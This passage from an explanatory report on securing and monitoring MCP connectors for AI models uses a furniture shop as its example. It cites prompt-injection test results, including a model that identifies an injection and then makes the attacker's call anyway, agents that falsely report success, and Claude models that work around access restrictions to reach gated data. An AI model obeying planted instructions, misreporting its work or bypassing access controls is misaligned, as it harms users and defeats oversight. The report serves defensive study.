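**Model training** has produced the largest differences in the recent tests. In Shaikh and Montaruli's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 14.5% of the time and Sonnet 5 only 1.9%. Mistral's models got worse, from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. The attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones and could do worse against new ones. Customers also have little control over this defence. Shaikh and Montaruli note that no model provider guarantees a level of resistance by contract, and an update could change it.

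The shop should put narrow permissions first, since they limit the damage whatever the model or the email's contents. A model that resists planted instructions then makes misuse of the remaining permissions less likely.

### What the logs would show

A log of the GitHub leak could look like routine work. The assistant listed the bug reports, read some files and proposed a code change. Each call was well formed, succeeded and used the user's valid token. A paragraph in one bug report prompted the last two calls, but a log that keeps only tool names and outcomes doesn't include that text. The attacker might also edit or delete the report later, so an investigator can't count on finding the original on GitHub.

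The first WhatsApp test is harder still to reconstruct. The malicious server received requests for its list of tools but no tool calls, so it would be missing from any log that records only calls. The WhatsApp server would show a message sent from the user's own account. An investigator would need the tool definitions the client had at the time, which Anthropic's transcripts don't include. For an attack through an email or a bug report, the copy of the tool result in the transcript would usually be enough.

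Stored text can also reveal attacks that failed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 attack runs on one agent. Under its main scoring method, 5.6% succeeded fully and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, hostile text reached the model but the trace showed neither full nor partial success. With only a log of actions, the shop would have no reason to look at runs like these, even though each would mean that someone had managed to get hostile text to the model.

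Refusals are useful to a security team for the same reason. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times with an explanation that cited the poisoned description. If an assistant at the shop gave one such refusal, an administrator could disconnect the server before a colleague with a weaker model used it. But the administrator can't rely on the model's words alone, because in 4 of the 10 runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

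A gateway can also check for suspicious sequences of calls, such as reading text from strangers, then reading private data, then writing somewhere public. This check could have raised an alert in the GitHub case without analyzing the bug report's text. At the furniture shop, it could also flag the support worker's ordinary request, which involves reading a stranger's email in a private mailbox and writing to a tracker that contractors can see. The shop would have to configure the gateway to allow routine transfers, and an attacker who used only those transfers would not trigger an alert.

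## Vulnerable, exposed and malicious connector servers

An attacker who can't mislead the model may still break in through the connector's server. An MCP server is ordinary software, with bugs, stored passwords and third-party code. The furniture shop can't inspect the servers behind its two connectors, so it depends on their makers, public disclosures and whatever checks the assistant provider does.

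### Familiar flaws with an unusual caller

Four old weaknesses matter most for a connector:

- **Unchecked input.** Suppose the tracker's search tool pastes the model's search words straight into a database query. Some text would then change the query itself, and a search could return every ticket in the system. The same mistake with an operating-system command can give an outsider control of the server.
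- **Weak separation between customers.** The tracker company keeps many companies' tickets in one system, and its code must limit every request to the caller's own company. One missing check could show the shop's tickets to a competitor.
- **Exposed secrets.** Servers hold keys to databases and other services. If an error message includes a key, the key enters the model's context and may end up in a transcript or in a call to a different connector.
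- **Compromised dependencies.** Developers build servers from packages written by others. A malicious update to one package runs with all the access the server has.

These flaws are easier to reach when a model makes the calls. In a conventional application, programmers decide in advance the order in which operations can run. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) explains that with MCP, the model chains calls and writes their arguments at run time, so a flaw can affect much more than a single request.

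A stranger would normally need an account on the tracker to exploit a bug in its search page. With the assistant in between, the stranger can email the shop instead. If the model copies a phrase from that email into a search, the phrase reaches the tracker with the support worker's valid token. This can happen without the model obeying any planted instruction.

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, even within one server. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to put a forbidden command in a file, then have the first tool run the file. A programmer who reviewed each tool separately could miss this, because neither tool's code calls the other.

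An open server's tool list can also help attackers decide where to look. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that the list is a machine-readable inventory of everything the server can do.

### What three studies measured in 2026

| | Kumar and colleagues | Padilla | Zha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March | August | November |
| Sample | 222 Python projects on GitHub with more than 100 stars, downloaded in January 2026 | 640 servers that answered over the internet in July 2026, of which 414 went through full testing | Source code of 10,121 servers from GitHub and four marketplaces, collected from April to July 2025 |
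| Method | Automated code scanners | Test requests to live servers | Code analysis with a language model, covering single tools and combinations |
| Main result | 86.0% of projects had at least one flagged weakness | 68 reportable vulnerabilities | 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of them involving several tools |
| Confirmation | No rate published | The author checked all 68 by hand | 124 of 150 sampled reports worked in a sandbox |

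The scanners that Kumar and colleagues used produced 15,962 findings. Missing authorisation checks made up 30.4% of them, and SQL injection, the database flaw described above, made up 6.7%. A scanner can't easily tell whether a missing check matters. For example, a local server that only its own user can start may not need a sign-in. The researchers sent maintainers working exploits with their reports, so they confirmed some findings, but they don't say what share.

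They also rated 66% of the 191 flagged projects as "High" or "Very High" risk. The rating places each project on a scale between the lowest and highest scores in the sample, so the worst project would always be rated "Very High", however safe the whole group was. Their evidence for "exploit chains" is also weak. Among projects with a weakness in their tools, 87% also had one in access control or related protections, but a large overlap was to be expected because missing authorisation alone affected 154 of the 191 projects (81%).

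Zha and colleagues tested combinations of tools in a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 19 multi-tool flaws across nine of them. When they ran only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 harmful effects occurred. One flaw let a hostile web page obtain a file from the user's computer through a popular browser-automation server. The vendor first called the report out of scope, then fixed the file handling about two weeks later.

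The sample is too unlike the full collection to justify applying its 82.7% confirmation rate to all 27,123 reports, which would give some 22,000 vulnerabilities. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the multi-tool reports in the full collection but none in the sample. Several reports can also describe the same defect. The system also misses real flaws. With its filters switched off, it found 44 more on the same 100 servers, along with far more false alarms. It checks only combinations within one server, so it would not examine a path from the shop's mailbox to its tracker.

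Padilla's study has the most direct evidence about servers in use, but one person built the testing software, ran it and judged the results. Some confirmations are indirect. In one high-severity case, a server would fetch any web address it received. Padilla concluded that it could reach its cloud provider's internal credentials service because the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, but a failed connection attempt could also be slow. The study counts 687 tools listed as able to run system commands without requiring a credential, but it identified them largely from their names and descriptions, and one server can have many such tools.

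Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of these used keys or fixed tokens, so not all were open to everyone. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers offered tools without requiring any credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had gone. Many were probably experiments, so they are a poor guide to established commercial connectors. The turnover also makes it hard to know whether anyone has fixed a flaw, because a vulnerable server can come back at a new address.

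The 86%, 91.8% and 82.7% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the three studies agree. The first is the share of projects with any scanner warning, the second is the share of servers without one kind of sign-in, and the third is how often one detection system was right. Many unconfirmed warnings can turn out to be wrong. When Zha and colleagues ran Semgrep, a common code scanner, on their 100 servers, only 27 of its 141 reports were correct. Kumar and colleagues used different scanners, so their findings may be more or less accurate.

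The studies show that unchecked input and weak access control are common in publicly available servers. They don't estimate how likely a particular connector in an assistant's directory is to be vulnerable, so the shop would learn more from asking the tracker company how it tests for these two problems.

### MCP Inspector: a test tool that accepted commands from strangers

MCP Inspector is the official tool for trying out a server during development. It consists of a web page and a small program on the developer's computer that can start local MCP servers. Before version 0.14.1, that program didn't check who was sending it requests. According to the advisory for CVE-2025-49596, published in June 2025, an unauthenticated request could make it run commands on the developer's machine. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

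Oligo Security found the problem and reported it to Anthropic. The company showed that a malicious website could reach the tool through the developer's browser, so keeping the tool off the internet was not enough to protect it. The fixed version requires a secret token for each session and checks where requests come from.

Developers' computers are attractive targets because they often hold source code and keys to live systems. Connector makers also can't easily avoid MCP Inspector, because Anthropic asks them to test every tool with it before submitting a connector.

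Researchers discovered this flaw by examining the software, not attack logs. Logs might not have helped a victim much. The program had no sign-in, so it could not have recorded who was calling it, and a hostile command would have run under the developer's own account. The request was local, so a network gateway would have missed it. The best evidence would have come from security software on the developer's computer that records which program starts which. To find out who was at risk, an employer needed a list of installed developer tools with their version numbers.

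### Asana: one customer's data shown to another

Asana, which makes project management software, launched its MCP server on 1 May 2025, discovered a flaw on 4 June and took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, as Lyons reported for The Register. SANS's security newsletter, *NewsBites*, attributes the problem to incomplete access control, which meant users could receive other customers' data, but only of the types they were allowed to see. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), this could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers and said it wasn't an outside hack.

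TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the service was "leaking data for a month". That assumes the bug was there from the launch and that data was passing between customers throughout. Asana said only that the bug could have exposed certain information to other MCP users. It gave no details of the coding error in its incident report, so outsiders can't tell whether data leaked for the whole month.

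Asana found the bug itself and notified customers 12 days later, on 16 June. UpGuard, a security company, reports that customers could request logs and metadata about their MCP use and ask which of their users' data others may have read. SANS advised administrators to review their access logs and AI-generated answers for anything that seemed to belong to another organisation.

If the furniture shop had used Asana, its own logs would show what its employees had requested, and perhaps some of another company's data in the results, but not whether another company had read the shop's projects. To find that out, the shop would need Asana's server logs, and those logs would have to record both the company that made each request and the company that owned the data returned. An entry with only the caller and the tool would have looked normal. Copies of exposed data may also have remained in other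 customers' chat histories, which Asana could not search or delete.

### postmark-mcp: a useful package that turned malicious

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email. In 2025, someone with no connection to the company published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It let an assistant send email through Postmark, and its first 15 versions did what users expected. The next version, 1.0.16, released in September, also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled.

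Koi Security, which checks software packages for threats, noticed the change when its scanner flagged the new version's behaviour. The package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that several hundred organisations were affected, based on a guess that a fifth of the downloads were in active use. The author removed the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept forwarding email until their users deleted them.

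This attack would have passed many of the checks in use today. The change was in the tool's code, so its description could stay the same, and a stored fingerprint of the definition would have raised no alert. The email arrived, so the server could accurately report success. The package ran locally, out of reach of a network gateway.

Comparing the assistant's transcript with the email service's delivery log could reveal it. The transcript shows the recipients that the model chose, and the log shows everyone who got the message, so an address that appears only in the log must have come from something in between. Many development projects also keep a lockfile, which lists the exact package versions they installed and shows whether version 1.0.16 was ever among them. Without one, an organisation that had since updated or deleted the package might struggle to tell whether it had been exposed.

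### What registries and directories check first

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, mainly checks who is publishing. Publishers must prove they own the name they publish under, for instance through a GitHub account or a web domain. According to the Model Context Protocol project, Docker packages must also contain a label that matches the server's registered name, and the registry leaves code scanning to others. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so it doesn't cover an honest server with a serious security flaw.

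Assistant providers check connectors more thoroughly because their directories are part of their own products. Anthropic then gives some Community connectors a closer review, in which people test every tool. Connectors that pass receive the Verified label. Developers can't apply for this review. Anthropic chooses connectors that look highly useful to Claude's users, so a Community label may mean only that a connector is new or specialised.

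The criteria are the same for both labels, and several of them would help the shop:

- A connector can't have one catch-all tool that both reads and changes data. Separate tools make approval rules easier to set, and they make logs more informative, because the tool's name shows whether a call could have changed anything.
- Descriptions must match what the tools do. They may not contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to use software that the user didn't ask for.
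- A server must connect to its maker's own service or to one it has a legitimate right to pass requests to, and its web domain should match the service. This makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company.
- Connectors may not transfer money.

Anthropic's directory policy also forbids connectors from collecting conversation data they don't need, even for logging. The tracker company therefore can't add a field to its ticket tool for Claude to fill with the support worker's original request, even though that would help with debugging.

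OpenAI distributes connectors to ChatGPT users inside packages called plugins. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer submitting one must verify an individual or business identity and prove control of the server's domain. The developer must also provide a test account, a video and eight test cases, five in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act.

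OpenAI may reject a plugin that returns personal data its privacy policy doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also advises developers to remove unnecessary internal identifiers from results, including trace and request IDs. This reduces what users and models see, but it also means the shop can't quote one of those IDs when asking the tracker company about a failed call. A connector maker that follows this advice should still keep the identifiers in its own logs.

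### What can change after listing

Anthropic lets connector makers change their tools without resubmitting them, but it requires a new review if a published connector changes its display name, and a reviewer must approve edits to the tool names shown in the directory. The tracker company could therefore add a tool that deletes tickets to its server before a reviewer had approved adding that tool's name to the directory.

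In its policy, Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews", but it is unclear how the ongoing reviews work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that connectors had no scheduled re-review. The current version omits that sentence but doesn't describe a schedule. By contrast, Anthropic repeats its validation and security scan of a plugin whenever the plugin's files change.

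OpenAI keeps a copy of each approved tool definition and scans published servers daily. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and when a developer changes an existing tool, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. This process directly defends against malicious changes to a definition after approval.

OpenAI stores the definition but no copy of the server software that carries out the calls, and changes to that software take effect immediately. If a connector maker changed the software as the developer of `postmark-mcp` did, and left the definition alone, the daily comparison would show no difference.

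### What a label does not guarantee

Anthropic states that Verified status is not a security audit or a guarantee of how a connector will perform. The status also has little effect on what a connector can do. Once the user grants access, a Community connector's tools get the same access as a Verified connector's, though only Verified connectors can embed other websites in their interactive pages.

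Testing every tool can show that the tools work, but it may reveal little about whether customers' data is properly separated. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ask for a test account with sample data. A reviewer looking for a bug like Asana's would need accounts at two companies and would have to try to read one company's data from the other's account. OpenAI's sample submission includes a request for notes from a workspace the user can't access, but the developer writes these tests, and the plugin passes if it declines to act. If the model refuses before calling the server, the server's access check remains untested.

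None of the three 2026 studies compares connectors that passed a directory's review with ones that didn't, so there is no good measure of how much review lowers the risk. Review probably screens out broken tools, careless descriptions and some impostors.

For its two remote connectors, the shop could ask each maker for the results of an independent security test and a commitment to report incidents within a set number of days. It should also ask whether the server's logs record whose data each call returned, and whether the shop could see the entries about its own data. If an employee needs a local server, the shop can install a fixed version, keep a copy of it and have someone review the changes before each update.

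## Failed calls, repeated actions and wrong tool choices

The furniture shop's use of a connector can go wrong even without an attacker or a security flaw. The tracker may be offline, the model may choose the wrong team, or the assistant may tell the support worker that a ticket exists when it doesn't. Monitoring can easily count failures that produce an error message, but some of the most damaging failures appear as successes in every log.

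### What an error rate counts

An error rate is usually the share of recorded tool calls that failed or returned an error. How well it captures a failure depends on where the failure happens:

| Failure | Example | Does an error rate count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The client can't reach the tracker | Only in records kept on the client's side |
| Sign-in | The support worker's access token has expired | It depends on the metric; the one on Anthropic's dashboard leaves these out |
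| Timeout | The client stops waiting before the reply arrives | Yes in the client's records, but the tracker may record a success |
| Tool error | The tracker has no team called "billing" | Yes, if the metric looks inside results as well as at web status codes |
| Wrong arguments | The ticket goes to the German billing team instead of the British one | Only if the server rejects the arguments |
| Wrong tool | The model adds a comment to an old ticket instead of opening a new one | No |
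| False success | The assistant reports a ticket that the tracker never saved | No |

An error message doesn't always show where the fault lies. *`Tool execution failed` が出るとき、まず見るべき切り分け* (claudehowto, 2026), a Japanese troubleshooting post, collects bug reports from users who saw the message "Tool execution failed" in Anthropic's software. In one report, Claude Desktop fetched a local server's list of tools but never sent it the tool call. In another, calls failed only for tools whose definitions described the format of their output. In a third, the Gmail connector's search failed while its labelling tools worked. The post doesn't reproduce the faults, so their causes are unconfirmed.

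In the first two reports, no call reached the server, so its error rate would not have changed. A connector maker could still notice such a problem if clients kept requesting the tool list but made fewer tool calls.

### Wrong choices and false reports of success

A server can catch some wrong arguments by checking them against the tool's input schema. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol allows more detailed schemas, with alternatives and conditions. The tracker could now require an order number whenever a ticket concerns a refund, and reject a call without one. The rejection would count as an error, and the model could correct its mistake. But this check wouldn't catch a correctly formatted order number that belongs to a different customer.

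Many failures happen outside the tool calls altogether. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, tested 20 models on questions that they could answer only by using real MCP servers. An automated system then assigned a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
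| Called no tool | 10.5% |
| Didn't recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Wrote malformed arguments | 6.9% |
| Other reasoning mistakes | 9.9% |

Of these causes, only malformed arguments and failed recovery would normally leave an error in a log of tool calls. Together they account for about 17% of the failures.

The pattern also varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped too early in 42.8% of its failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.8%. Opus 4.7 more often gathered the evidence but combined it wrongly (25.0% of its failures). A connector's log would look normal after either kind of failure.

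In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that change records, such as refunds and booking changes. Their test environment, ThinkingBox, gives a model a simulated customer and a set of MCP tools, then checks the final state of the database. On average, 79.9% of each model's failures involved trouble with tools. Models failed to recover from errors, unmet conditions or unsuccessful searches, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, the model changed a record but left it in the wrong state.

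Bandi and colleagues attributed only 36.7% of failures to tool calls, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. A server can reject a call for more reasons when a task changes records than when it mostly looks things up. The research teams also defined their categories differently, and both gave each failure a single label, even if several things had gone wrong. The percentages therefore roughly show what failures look like but don't measure their causes.

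False reports of success are the hardest failures to notice because the user has no reason to check. In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special-requests field was still empty. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes to the database, so neither the final message nor the list of successful calls reliably showed that the task was complete.

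The remedy is to check the record itself. Kundu (2026) writes in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* that ThinkingBox grades agents on "the records they leave behind". The host could do something similar in normal use by fetching each new ticket and comparing it with the call that created it. This takes an extra call, and it catches tickets that the tracker failed to save but not ones that the model misdirected. Someone at the shop could catch misdirected tickets by comparing a sample of tickets with the original requests.

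### Reliability over many steps

A small failure rate per call adds up over a long task. Suppose a task needs 20 calls, each with a 98% chance of success, and one failure ruins the task. If the calls are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the task succeeds about 67% of the time. Allowing one retry for each failed call raises this to about 99%:

```text
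20 calls, no retries        0.98^20           ≈ 0.668
1 call, up to two attempts  1 - 0.02 × 0.02   = 0.9996
20 calls, one retry each    0.9996^20         ≈ 0.992
```

Retries help so much here because a call fails for good only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 2,500 calls. Without retries, each call would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time for the same reliability.

The independence assumption is weak because failures tend to share a cause. If the tracker is down, a retry two seconds later fails too. A retry also can't help if the support worker lacks permission or the model repeats the same wrong argument. Suppose half of the failures, or 1% of calls, have a lasting cause and a retry fixes all the others. The 20-call task would then succeed about 82% of the time instead of 99%.

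When failures share a cause, long tasks can also be more reliable than the simple calculation suggests. In an extreme case, the tracker is down for 2% of tasks and works perfectly for the rest. Individual calls and whole tasks then both succeed 98% of the time on average, and immediate retries don't help because the tracker is still down. To predict how often long tasks will succeed, the shop therefore needs to know whether failures come singly or in clusters, as well as the average success rate per call.

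Repeated attempts at the same task can be far from independent. Li and colleagues ran each of 507 tasks 20 times, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5% of them, and its success rate on the rest averaged about 36%. Some tasks were much harder for it than others, so after failing a task once, it was more likely to fail it again.

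In the same experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 10.9%. The researchers reset the database before each attempt. The furniture shop can't reset its tracker, so if an assistant there kept retrying until it succeeded, every failed attempt could leave behind a wrong ticket, an extra comment or a refund.

### How a timeout can create a second ticket

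A timeout means that the client received no reply in time, but the tracker may still have done the work. The request may never have reached the tracker, the tracker may have received it and failed, or the tracker may have created the ticket and then lost the connection before its reply got through. Sending the request again is useful in the first two cases but creates a duplicate ticket in the third.

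The support worker may never learn that the assistant created two tickets. The assistant reports the number of the second ticket, but the billing team receives both, and two people may each refund the shopper. The tracker's log shows two successful calls, while the client's log shows one timeout and one success, which looks like a normal recovery.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Searching the mailbox is idempotent, and so is setting a ticket's status to "closed". Creating a ticket, adding a comment and sending an email normally aren't. A server can make them safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique value that the client attaches to one intended action and reuses if it has to resend the request. With invented times, the exchange looks like this:

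```text
10:42:00  Client sends create_ticket with key 7f3a
10:42:04  Tracker saves T-4182 and stores its number under key 7f3a
10:42:05  Connection drops before the reply reaches the client
10:42:30  Client sends create_ticket again with key 7f3a
10:42:31  Tracker finds key 7f3a and returns T-4182
```

The tracker has to save the ticket and the key together. If it saved the ticket first and crashed before storing the key, the repeated request would create a duplicate. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with different arguments, because that probably means the client has a bug. It needs to keep keys for longer than any client might retry.

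The tracker can't rely on MCP's existing identifiers to recognise a repeated request. A resent request gets a new request number. A trace identifier may stay the same, but it covers everything that follows from the support worker's message. If she asked for two tickets at once, both calls would share it, and the tracker would wrongly treat the second as a duplicate. Tool annotations can include a hint that a tool is safe to repeat, but the hint doesn't make it safe.

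Whether a retry reuses the key also depends on which part of the system retries. If the client's software resends a call automatically, it can easily reuse the key. If the model retries after reading an error message, the host may treat the new call as a separate action and give it a new key. Retries can also multiply. If a client makes up to three attempts and a gateway makes up to three for each of those, the tracker could receive nine requests.

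Basing the key on the task is one way to cover the model's own retries. The shop could use the identifier of the shopper's email, so the tracker creates only one ticket for each email, whoever asks for it. But this would also block a legitimate second ticket if the shopper complained about a late delivery in the same email.

If the tracker doesn't support keys, the assistant should search for the ticket before it tries to create it again. Searching is less reliable than using a key, because a new ticket may take a few seconds to appear in the results. For long jobs, the protocol's Tasks extension reduces the problem by letting the server reply at once with a task identifier. But if that reply is lost, the client still can't tell whether the job has started.

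Error rates are little help in finding duplicates. A better alert would flag two successful calls from the same account to the same tool, with nearly identical arguments, within a few minutes. Some matches would be harmless, such as when two customers have the same complaint, so a person should check them before deleting anything.

### Too many tools

Every tool definition the host gives the model takes up space in its context. Models read text as word fragments called tokens (unrelated to access tokens), and a context holds a limited number of them. In November 2025 Anthropic gave an example in which 58 tools from five servers used about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Long tool lists cost money on each turn and leave less room for emails, tickets and earlier messages.

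Having many tools also makes it harder to choose the right one. The shop's assistant might have separate search tools for email, tickets and shared files, all with similar descriptions. In MCP-Atlas, models had an average of only 15 tools per task and needed about four, yet choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of 9.0% of failures. An assistant with dozens of connectors could have hundreds of tools to choose from.

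One remedy is to load tool definitions only when a task requires them. The model starts with a search tool, describes the task, and receives a few matching definitions. Anthropic reported that this cut the tokens used for definitions by about 85%. On the company's internal MCP tests, it raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. These results come from the vendor and cover models that are no longer current. The stronger model's accuracy improved much less, so today's models may see even smaller improvements, though they would still use fewer tokens.

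The search for tools can fail too. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a benchmark for very large tool sets, criticises earlier retrieval methods for following rigid steps that adapt poorly when a call fails. If the search doesn't return the tracker's `create_ticket` tool, the model may tell the support worker that it can't open tickets, and the tracker company's logs won't show the failure. The host therefore needs to log what the model searched for and which tool definitions it received.

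Connector makers can also offer fewer tools. GoodBarber's *From 166 MCP tools to 34* describes one such attempt. A smaller set uses less context and leaves the model fewer similar names to confuse. But merging tools can replace wrong tool choices with wrong arguments. If the tracker had a single `update_ticket` tool instead of separate tools for closing, reopening and reassigning tickets, the model could still supply the wrong action as an argument.

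### How current models score

Several benchmarks test models on real or realistic MCP servers, but they measure different things, and their scores aren't interchangeable. MCPMark (2025) runs a script after each task to check whether the environment is in the right state. Toolathlon also uses scripts, while MCP-Universe checks answers with programs that can look up live data. Li and colleagues built ThinkingBox-Bench on simulated businesses instead of public services.

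| Benchmark | Tasks | Servers and tools | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 36 servers, 220 tools | An AI judge compares the final answer with a list of facts |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | 507 | 5 simulated businesses, 27 to 38 tools each | Programs check the final records; 30 tasks also have rules for the reply |
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 11 servers, 133 tools | Programs check the answer |
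| MCPMark | 127 | 5 servers, about 50 tools | A script checks the final state |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 32 servers, 604 tools | A script checks the outcome |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 70 servers, 527 tools | An AI judge assesses the result as a whole |

The highest scores on Scale AI's MCP-Atlas benchmark are now 88.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. Scale AI's list doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

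The 88% pass rate can include partly wrong answers, because the judge gives each expected fact a full, half or zero mark and a task passes if the average is at least 75%. An answer with three correct facts and one wrong one would pass. The benchmark also doesn't score side effects, so a model that created two tickets and described one correctly would lose no marks.

Comparing older MCP-Atlas scores with current ones exaggerates how fast models have improved. In April 2026 Scale AI changed the judge, began retrying temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 54.1% in Scale AI's *open sourcing mcp atlas*, and it has 70.3% on the current list. Much of that increase must come from the new rules. Under the revised method, the top score has risen from 82.2% to 88.1%.

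Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks are public, and most models did better on those than on the private half. OpenAI's models had the largest average gap, at 8.4 points. This is a reason to prefer scores that include the private tasks, though Bandi and colleagues don't treat it as proof that the models had seen the public ones in training.

Models do much worse on ThinkingBox-Bench, where they have to leave the right records behind:

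| Model | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored lower than the older GPT-5.4, so a newer model won't necessarily handle an employer's tasks better. Performance also depends heavily on the type of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% at car insurance tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest retail score, at 82.2%, but across the whole benchmark it passed all 20 attempts on only 17.6% of tasks. A shop that tries each task once before adopting a model could easily overestimate how reliable it is.

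Toolathlon scores are in a similar range. Agentpedia reports first-attempt scores from Anthropic of 61.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 59.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 averaged 19.8 turns and Opus 4.8 averaged 24.5, so an early mistake has many chances to cause later ones.

Training on checked outcomes can make a model more consistent. Kundu and Milletari report that a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewarded Qwen3.8-27B for leaving correct records, raised the number of tasks it passed all 20 times from 38 to 107. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Li and colleagues report a pass rate of 10.9% for the original model, which would be about 55 tasks rather than 38. The trained model still failed at least once on almost four-fifths of the tasks in the benchmark.

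### How developers build MCP applications

The application around the model decides whether to retry a call, pass on an error or stop. Majeed and colleagues studied 1,723 public applications and found that 81.1% used an official development kit to communicate with servers, while 18.9% used custom code. Custom code can follow the protocol correctly, but its developers have to update it themselves when the protocol changes. For example, the July 2026 revision changed the error code for a missing resource, and a client that checks only for the old error code would misread the new one.

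Applications also store their lists of servers in different places. Of those in the study, 85.2% kept the list in a file, but only 30.7% of the applications that used files had the most common file name, `mcp.json`. Software that searches employees' computers for MCP servers therefore can't rely on a single file name. An engineer investigating a missing tool may first have to find where the application keeps its settings.

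In 77.2% of the applications, users could switch servers or tools on and off, which offers some protection against wrong tool choices because a model can't run a disabled tool. Another 20.0% had neither this control nor an approval step, so a mistaken call would run immediately. Majeed and colleagues read the applications' code without running them, so they couldn't determine how often such mistakes happen or whether official kits prevent them.

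The consequences of a mistaken or repeated call are probably growing. Majeed and colleagues cite a study by Stein of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage. Repeating one of these actions, such as a refund, can cost a business money, whereas a repeated search usually wastes only a little time.

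## Approving actions, and cases where agents went beyond their task

Once the support worker has signed in to the tracker, the scopes on her access token limit what the assistant can do there. Within that limit, she and the shop can decide which actions the model may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. A wrong search does little harm, but a wrong refund costs money, and showing an address to a stranger can't be undone.

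### Permissions for each tool

Many assistants let people set a permission for each of a connector's tools. The options are usually to let the assistant use the tool without asking, make it ask first or block the tool. The shop might allow the email search, require confirmation for `create_ticket` and block the tool that deletes tickets. An employee's settings apply only to that employee, but an administrator can set rules for the whole staff and stop employees from loosening them.

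A permission attached to a tool's name applies regardless of the arguments. Permission to use `create_ticket` covers both a routine ticket containing an order number and a ticket that puts a home address in a queue contractors can read. A gateway can apply a rule to the arguments if it can detect addresses. Otherwise, the shop has to require confirmation for every ticket or for none.

Tool permissions also apply only to the connector. Suppose the support worker uses Anthropic's browser extension and is signed in to the tracker's website. The model could delete a ticket through the website even though the shop has blocked the connector's deletion tool. Anthropic says it guards the extension's actions on websites with classifiers (models that sort actions into safe and unsafe), but warns that the extension still carries inherent risks. To rule out deletion, the shop would have to remove her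 account's permission to delete tickets in the tracker.

### Why a read-only label proves little

Some assistants skip confirmation for tools labelled read-only, but the connector's maker writes that label and may be dishonest or forget to update it. If the tracker company changed its `get_ticket` tool so that opening a ticket also marked it as "seen", the old label would be wrong, and the billing team might overlook a complaint that nobody had read.

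A read-only account is a much firmer limit because the service enforces it. Claude Tag, which puts Claude in a company's Slack channels, uses its own service accounts there, and Anthropic says its connections to the databases BigQuery and Snowflake run read-only queries. If the database account behind such a connection lacks write permission, the model can't change data by mistake, regardless of how the tool is labeled.

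Reading data can also do harm. The connector's maker receives the text of each search, so a search for the shopper's name and address discloses both. An agent may also read data it isn't allowed to see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions to reach data that its owners had put behind an access token or a fee. A rule that approved all reading would have allowed those actions.

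### What a confirmation shows and leaves out

For tools that need approval, the assistant pauses and shows the user a dialog. An invented one for the shop's ticket might look like this:

```text
The assistant wants to use create_ticket (Tracker)

Title:        Customer charged twice for one order
Team:         billing
Description:  Complaint received by email this morning. The customer
              says that...                              [Show more]

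[Allow once]    [Always allow]    [Deny]
```

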